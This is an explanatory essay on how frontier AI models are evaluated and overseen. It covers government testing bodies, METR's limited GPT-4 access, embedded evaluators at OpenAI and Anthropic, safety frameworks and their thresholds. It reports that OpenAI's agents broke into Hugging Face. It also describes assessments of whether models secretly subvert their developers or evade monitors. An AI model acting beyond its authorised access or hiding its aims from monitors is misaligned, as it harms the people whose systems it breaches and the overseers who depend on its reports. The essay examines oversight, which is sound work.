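The testing changed much less. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements, bringing the number of participating companies to five. The centre's director, Chris Fall, described the work as "measurement science". NIST hoped that the testing, which was voluntary, would lead to voluntary product improvements.

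The centre soon proved to have little protection. In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing assessments of models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt may not have been complete, because the centre's web page lists a mid-June assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. But by November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had officials informally reporting to a White House office.

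The administration could act against a model, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence on what happened, and that nobody in the federal government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to the centre.

OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may value competent testers, prefer testers who can't stop a release, or both. In June the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill to establish a centre within NIST by statute, which would make it harder to abolish. A permanent centre could still lack the power to make a developer hand over a model.

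### "Safety" went, "evaluation" stayed

Governments have renamed most of these bodies, some of them twice. The countries that agreed in Seoul to link their institutes called the group the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK institute as coordinator. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. It planned task groups on testing and evaluation and on "evaluation science", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

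TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The American centre, CAISI, became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still describes voluntary agreements and evaluations of risks to national security. It also tasks the centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

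The word "evaluation" has probably lasted because governments that disagree about regulation can all accept it. Measuring a model doesn't commit anyone to act on the result, so Lutnick could attack regulation and promise evaluation in the same statement. But the word also accurately describes what the staff do, and that alone might have been enough to keep it in use.

British ministers have recently gone a little further. In October 2026, Narayan suggested that the UK could develop expertise in "AI verification", which Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes as a young field concerned with whether AI complies with rules and standards. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check that developers were managing the risks. The government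 still offered the companies themselves the institute's support with "independent evaluation" of their models.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in July 2024 that evaluations alone could not establish that a model was safe, because a laboratory test doesn't show how people will use a product built on the model, and a small change such as further training can override its safety features. It said evaluations should be used alongside other measures, including incident reporting and monitoring after release. Its interviewees also said that evaluations didn't always change what companies did. The institute concluded that regulators needed new powers to scrutinise models independently, and possibly to block the release of any that appeared unsafe.

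The two institutes agreed on more than this suggests. The British government had written in 2023 that evaluations were not sufficient and might have fundamental limits. The Ada Lovelace Institute ranked three uses of evaluation by how workable they were at the time, putting gathering evidence for policy first, investigating a particular model or company second, and mandatory testing before release last. So it too doubted that the science was ready to decide every release.

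The government wanted to understand the technology before regulating it, but the Ada Lovelace Institute thought that companies would take evaluations seriously only if regulation gave them a reason to. It also thought that developers' secrecy was making good evaluations harder. If the institute was right, waiting for the science to mature before creating legal powers could slow the science, because evaluators would still depend on whatever access developers chose to give them.

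The UK institute doesn't seem to have answered this criticism directly. Ilott and Leung came closest in November 2024, when they wrote that evaluations gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". They also welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing as a critical step towards the power and independence it needed, but the institute still had no statutory powers two years later.

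Narayan promised in October 2026 to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The following month, the Commons committee called for a law creating a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator would be able to require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a model's release.

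## How independent are evaluators who do not call themselves auditors?

Outside evaluators are more independent of frontier developers than they were in 2023, mainly because some can now publish findings the developer dislikes. But developers still choose their evaluators and largely decide what those evaluators see. In 2023, developers decided nearly everything, as the testing of GPT-4 shows.

### The test of GPT-4

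GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's risks, says that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was given early access "as a part of our expert red teaming efforts". OpenAI therefore counted ARC's test among the attacks by specialists it had invited. ARC's team, now called METR, received several versions of the model to test for power-seeking. It couldn't fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task), and it never had the version that OpenAI released.

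Both limits could have made GPT-4 look less capable than it was. The released version could work with more text at once and was sometimes better at solving problems, so it might have finished long tasks that the earlier versions could not. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses of this kind had held the earlier versions back. Fine-tuning might have raised performance further. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make "a reliable judgment" of the model's risky capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public before anyone outside the company had done this testing.

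### Why METR said it had audited nothing

Some people thought METR was an auditor or was about to become one. METR replied that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations.

METR did all of this work under non-disclosure agreements, and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The responsibility matters as well as the right, because an evaluator that is merely allowed to speak can keep quiet about a bad result to stay on good terms with the company, and nobody will know.

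There was also no formal expectation that the results would inform a company's decision to release a model, so a launch could have gone ahead even if METR had reported something alarming. METR said it had lacked the access for "a proper evaluation", so by its own account the work fell short of an evaluation, let alone an audit.

METR added that it didn't need to be an auditor. Its priority was the science of evaluation, and it wanted to design tests that governments, companies or other outsiders could run. It was open to becoming a formal third-party evaluator, depending partly on whether governments would require access and whether companies would grant it. This position was candid but also convenient, since it is hard to blame an organisation for missing a danger if it never claimed to provide oversight.

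### Six days at OpenAI

By the summer of 2026, METR could publish an account of a developer's failure, which it couldn't do in 2023. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the software company Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI let researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. CNBC (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for this.

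The three investigators initially had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not read all the material themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

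Even so, the public learned things from the inquiry that it could otherwise have learned only from OpenAI, if at all. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident. He called its staff "outside auditors", the title METR had declined. Like auditors, they worked from a company's confidential records and reported to outsiders, but OpenAI decided whether to let them in and for how long.

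### The pledge to embed evaluators

The attack also led companies to promise more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators among the company's staff. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same and promised "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that mentions outside auditors or evaluators.

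CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that in negotiations Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

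Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

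Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. So evaluators look at the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the company's descriptions with details from Mother Jones and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

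| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months inside OpenAI, which selects the staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
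| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics said this wasn't what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She also said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

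Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had appointed them voluntarily, but he too thought the terms fell short of the pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes an OpenAI footnote conceding that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

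Anthropic's terms are clearly better for METR, but no other evaluator has received them so far. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, is on the lowest. Evaluators at that level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

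### How much time evaluators get

Embedded teams are still the exception. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio got four business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, one fewer than the two had agreed. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its assessment. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted a standard for their working conditions called AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

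Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed this on the companies having "all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses a rushed test may not get to test the model at all, and the developer can release it either way.

We know about SecureBio's four days of testing because AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Readers who know how little time the testers had can at least give a reassuring result less weight.

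### Who chooses what to examine

An evaluator with plenty of access can still spend its time on the wrong thing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. The November agreements leave some of the choice to the assessors. METR can decide which searches and experiments to run and can change course as it learns more. But the first phase of its alignment assessment covers a single training run, so METR probably won't find out if a model from another run has been misbehaving.

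Evaluators have good reasons to start with the largest run, since new dangers may well appear there first, and a team with a few months has to leave most things out. Auditors normally agree the scope with the company too, so doing this doesn't make an evaluator's work dependent. An agreed scope becomes a problem when the company can steer the assessor away from something it knows to be bad, and an outsider who has seen only one run has little chance of noticing.

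Apollo Research's assignment looks more like an audit, because it will check four stated claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Any of these could turn out to be false, and Apollo will publish its conclusions along with the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI calls both Apollo and Goodfire assessors, but Goodfire's staff will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. That may make the models safer, but it is closer to engineering support than to outside scrutiny.

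### Who controls publication

The biggest change since GPT-4 has been in what evaluators can publish. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

A report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows the value and limits of such rights. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausibly about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. One of METR's researchers, Ajeya Cotra, said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, which few companies would want an outside evaluator to say. But some of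 the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk were missing from the report. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow the acceleration.

Readers learned what METR concluded and that evidence was missing, but they couldn't check the reasoning. They had to trust METR, much as investors trust an auditor who has seen a company's books. This is much better than saying nothing, but it makes the independence of the people who saw the evidence even more important, because nobody else can correct them.

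OpenAI's terms for Apollo include similar rules on redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it, or establish it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

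This protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are mistaken, and an auditor would also want to corroborate such a story. But if the engineer says that a manager discouraged people from reporting problems, there may be no record of it, only what employees remember, and OpenAI decides whether to confirm it. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on the approved list. An engineer with a complaint about management might well prefer not to start that conversation.

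### Who pays

METR said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free access to models and computing power. It added that this access and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator that takes no fees still depends on developers for access to their next models.

Donors have made METR less dependent in other ways. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. With that much money, METR can survive financially if it loses a company's goodwill. Few other evaluators are likely to be so well funded.

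In September, Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and pay for their work directly. Another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Accenture's position is uncomfortably close to Arthur Andersen's at Enron, since a harsh report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk. But Accenture is large and probably needs Anthropic's money less than a small evaluator would.

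Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. It defended paying Accenture on the grounds that the work was urgent and no settled funding system existed, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Ownership can also affect an evaluator's independence. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. But an assessor whose client might one day buy it has a reason to please that client, and disclosing its fees would not reveal this.

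Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI:

- At $19 billion of spending: 0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million
- At $100 billion of spending: 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

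That is about what large American companies pay for financial audits. Assessors would also have to rotate so that nobody worked with the same company for too long, and they would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

The fund would stop a company from rewarding a lenient assessor with another contract. But the industry would still be paying, and companies might share an interest in keeping assessments mild, which is presumably why Koivula and Tlaie want civil society to help run the fund. A fund also can't make companies grant access, so an assessor with secure funding might still get only four days with a model.

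### Three dismissals

OpenAI's staff can also lose their jobs for helping evaluators, if three former employees are right about why they were fired. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody had told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he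 denied. He invited the company to write to him with any specific concerns.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three fired safety researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The leaders also said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

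The letter, addressed to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, asked the company to keep its promise to embed "third-party safety auditors", to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with all three requests. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

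Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published what the three did, and it may have legal or ethical reasons not to. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from a non-profit it has invited in. But the employees gave specific details of what managers told them, and OpenAI didn't address those details in its public reply.

The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI was justified. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. The letter had also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. November's approved lists make the rules clearer, and an engineer who is listed can presumably talk to Apollo without fearing for her job. But other engineers now have a new reason to avoid evaluators, and one of them may know about a problem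 that nobody has thought to ask about.

Korbak responded to the November announcement by arguing that embedded auditors need the same access as employees, and that outsiders brought in for one defined task would not serve the purpose. He thought OpenAI was quietly abandoning Altman's promise. He has an obvious grievance, but he had also spent the summer as the METR investigators' contact for technical questions.

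### Access through goodwill

The argument for partnership, as with the UK institute, is that a willing company shows an evaluator more than a hostile one would. Nobody can buy access to an unreleased model, its training records or an engineer's opinion of them the way fairness auditors could buy access to a face classifier. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown such things to people they trusted, and would probably have shown none of them to an outsider known for hostile reports.

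Evaluators who depend on the goodwill of the companies they evaluate may soften their findings without noticing. Koivula and Tlaie point to research on financial auditing, where dependence on the client systematically shifts findings in management's favour, even without outright fraud. An evaluator might choose a milder word, accept a doubtful redaction, or leave a question for next year. Each decision would look reasonable, and readers would have no harsher version of the report to compare it with.

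METR's recent work is evidence against the strongest version of this worry. It published unwelcome findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic within a few months, and each company still signed an agreement with it afterwards or kept it on. METR's reputation also gives it some leverage, because a company that dropped it would attract suspicion. But METR is unusually well funded and well known. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish findings from its work there, and the four days SecureBio had with Astra are more typical of the access a smaller evaluator can get.

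A developer's goodwill is also a poor guarantee of independence when the findings are worst. A developer can easily tolerate a critical report that is mildly embarrassing, but it would have far more reason to shorten a visit or narrow the next contract if a report might delay a model worth billions of dollars.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom banking regulators place permanently in the largest banks. They also work on site, see confidential records and get to know the staff, so close contact doesn't rule out independence. But a bank can't choose its regulator or remove the inspectors after an unfavourable report, whereas METR's six researchers are at Anthropic because the company invited them.

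## By what standard is a model judged, and who is qualified to judge it?

An assessor with full access and no ties to the developer still needs a standard to judge the model by. For frontier models, the closest thing to a standard is usually the developer's own frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. California, New York and the European Union have all drawn on these frameworks in their laws.

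### How a threshold works

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who advised ARC Evals, calls the promises in these frameworks if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the company must have risk mitigations Y in place and will delay release if it needs to. His example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

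OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. It reaches the Critical level if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too.

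These thresholds leave a lot to judgement. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose researchers ask 400 novices to attempt a harmless task that stands in for making a pathogen:

- With 2021 tools: 10 of 200 succeed (5%)
- With the model: 30 of 200 succeed (15%)

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But one assessor could point out that the model tripled the success rate, and another that 85% of its users still failed. Both would be right, and the threshold doesn't specify how much help counts as meaningful.

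Someone at the company has to settle it instead. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders | Staff experts, who draft a risk report, and other staff, who review it |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee |
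| Who oversees the decision | A committee of the board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees; both must approve if the case depends heavily on risks from competitors' models |
| Who can change the rules | OpenAI | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust |

### OpenAI's finding on Astra

On 7 August 2026, after internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

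Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

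This is strong evidence of dangerous skill. But one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI didn't say how many would be enough. The company erred on the side of caution and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. If it had decided that the evidence fell short, an outsider would have struggled to prove it wrong.

It would be just as hard to show whether OpenAI followed its rule afterwards. The April 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. To check whether OpenAI had followed the rule, an outsider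 would need to know when it specified its Critical standards, whether it had revised the rule since 2025 and what it counted as further development. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include this information, so it doesn't establish either compliance or a breach.

The decision to release Astra also depended on OpenAI's own judgement that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests with jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for harmful help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and separate monitoring might stop some of the requests it failed to refuse. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had already said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" even at the High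 level. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) went further and stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

### An outsider's accusation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required protections against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra protections applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

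The text partly supports each side. OpenAI's list of safeguards for a High cyber model includes protections against misalignment for any large-scale use inside the company, and it doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" is in the next column of the same table, in the column that describes the risks. Readers could take it as either background or a condition.

When a company and its critics disagree about its financial accounts, they can argue about a rule that somebody else wrote. OpenAI wrote the rule in this dispute, applied it and then interpreted it, publishing its clarification in the safety report for the disputed model. The Midas Project may still have been right. Its case was the most favourable kind for an outsider, because OpenAI had already declared the threshold crossed and the only question was what followed from that. Even so, it could get a ruling only from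 OpenAI, the company it had accused.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also thought that crossing a threshold under the old policy would have been so burdensome that the company had a reason not to admit it had done so.

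Anthropic replaced this rule before it had to pause, so it is hard to say the company broke it. A footnote in the earlier policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people had nevertheless read the pause as a firm promise, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

An outsider could check whether Anthropic follows some of the new rules, such as its promise of a risk report every three to six months. About once a year, a third party will also review whether the company has followed its main procedures. But this reviewer won't judge whether Anthropic was right about the risks.

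Those judgements have become harder to check against a fixed test. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It said fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is a sensible way to do research, but it gives up the fixed pass mark of an audit. The 2026 version of its policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and Anthropic admits people may differ widely on what counts as a good one.

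The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the models are "highly capable" and the public version is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether either condition applies. But it did put a number on the first. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

- Anthropic's threshold: 2 years of progress in 1 year = 2 times the earlier pace
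- METR's estimate of the acceleration: about 2 times, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times

A numerical threshold lets an outsider disagree with the company on shared terms, as Ajeya Cotra of METR did when she said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Whether Anthropic has done so remains unsettled, because METR's range spans the threshold and its comparison may use a different baseline. METR also needed Anthropic's confidential records to make its estimate. If Cotra is right, February's policy would mainly require more disclosure and perhaps an outside review. Anthropic would have to delay a model only in certain situations, such as when it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

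### A verdict or a list of considerations

*Independent Evaluations*, part of the US agency NTIA's March 2024 report on AI accountability, concluded that outside evaluations "styled as audits will require audit and auditor criteria". Such audits would need standards for both the system and the person examining it.

Financial auditors may be liable for false assurance. ForHumanity, a non-profit that commented on NTIA's plans, therefore thought AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. NTIA expected that without agreed standards, auditors might have to weigh many factors instead. Readers would then need to know what the auditor had examined and how, because two auditors could weigh the same facts differently.

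NTIA's list of what an audit should cover includes whether a system performs as its developer claims, which an auditor can answer yes or no. NTIA thought an audit could consist of that question alone, but it also wanted auditors to ask whether the developer had reduced risks "to a sufficient degree", used data of adequate quality and consulted the people affected. If a developer has excellent records and weak safeguards, the auditor has to decide how much each matters before reaching a single verdict, and two qualified people may well decide differently.

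Even agreed criteria can be too weak for a pass to be useful. NTIA cites Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu's term "audit-washing" for using weak audit criteria to give a misleading picture of an AI system.

ARC's more modest suggestion, in its comments to NTIA, was that developers testing their own models should state publicly which dangerous capabilities they were looking for, how, and what they would do if they found one. Frontier safety frameworks later included most of this. ARC called these company tests "internal audits", although its own evaluators took care not to call themselves auditors.

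### The case for provisional rules

Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) gives the fullest defence of publishing criteria before they are ready. He compares AI with nuclear power, where engineers can quantify the risks of a limited set of accidents, and with medicines, where regulators ask for trials with predefined measures of health. Nobody could do the same for AI-assisted weapons, because there were no past incidents to count and no dangerous models to study. Other industries had taken decades to develop mature risk management. If AI companies waited for theirs to mature before publishing criteria, they might build dangerous systems first.

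He therefore wanted companies to treat a safety policy like an early version of a product, which they release, test and improve. He thought critics who called the policies vague were comparing them with rigorous commitments that nobody was about to make, when the realistic alternative was probably no risk management until people understood the risks much better. He suggested that critics ask how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the questions they had left open.

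Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which removed the pause.

The history of one threshold supports him. In 2023 the ARC team built its tests around autonomous replication, and Anthropic used a similar capability as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later Anthropic decided that the level of capability it had first chosen did not call for those safeguards, and kept it only as a trigger for further testing. OpenAI also moved the capability to a list of those that need more research. If the companies could not have changed their rules, they might have put a lot of effort into the wrong danger.

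But rules that a company can revise whenever it likes may not bind it at all. The first version of OpenAI's framework covered persuasion, and rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The second version dropped the category because OpenAI thought it no longer met the criteria for inclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz found that argument entirely unpersuasive in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Anthropic revised its policy four more times after February, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July. By Karnofsky's measure the revisions could be a good sign, but they also mean that an assessor who started work in March might have finished under a different rule.

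Outsiders often can't tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because the rule had become inconvenient. Williams and Freund accept Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't have kept. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, partly because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation.

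Accounting rules change too, but companies don't write the rules for their own accounts. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), by David Manheim and colleagues, proposes a similar separation for AI. It argues that fixed standards would soon be out of date, and that a permanent board should develop and update audit methods. This would preserve most of what Karnofsky wants, since the rules could change as knowledge grew, but a developer couldn't relax a threshold just as its model approached it. The board would need experts whom developers also want to hire, and no developer would have to follow its rules unless a law or contract required it.

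Experts seem fairly open to thresholds set by third parties. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 51% to 78% agreed that such thresholds would be effective if crossing one triggered an immediate halt, and 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. But only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, and the survey assumed that the law would require each measure and competent regulators would oversee it.

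### Who counts as qualified?

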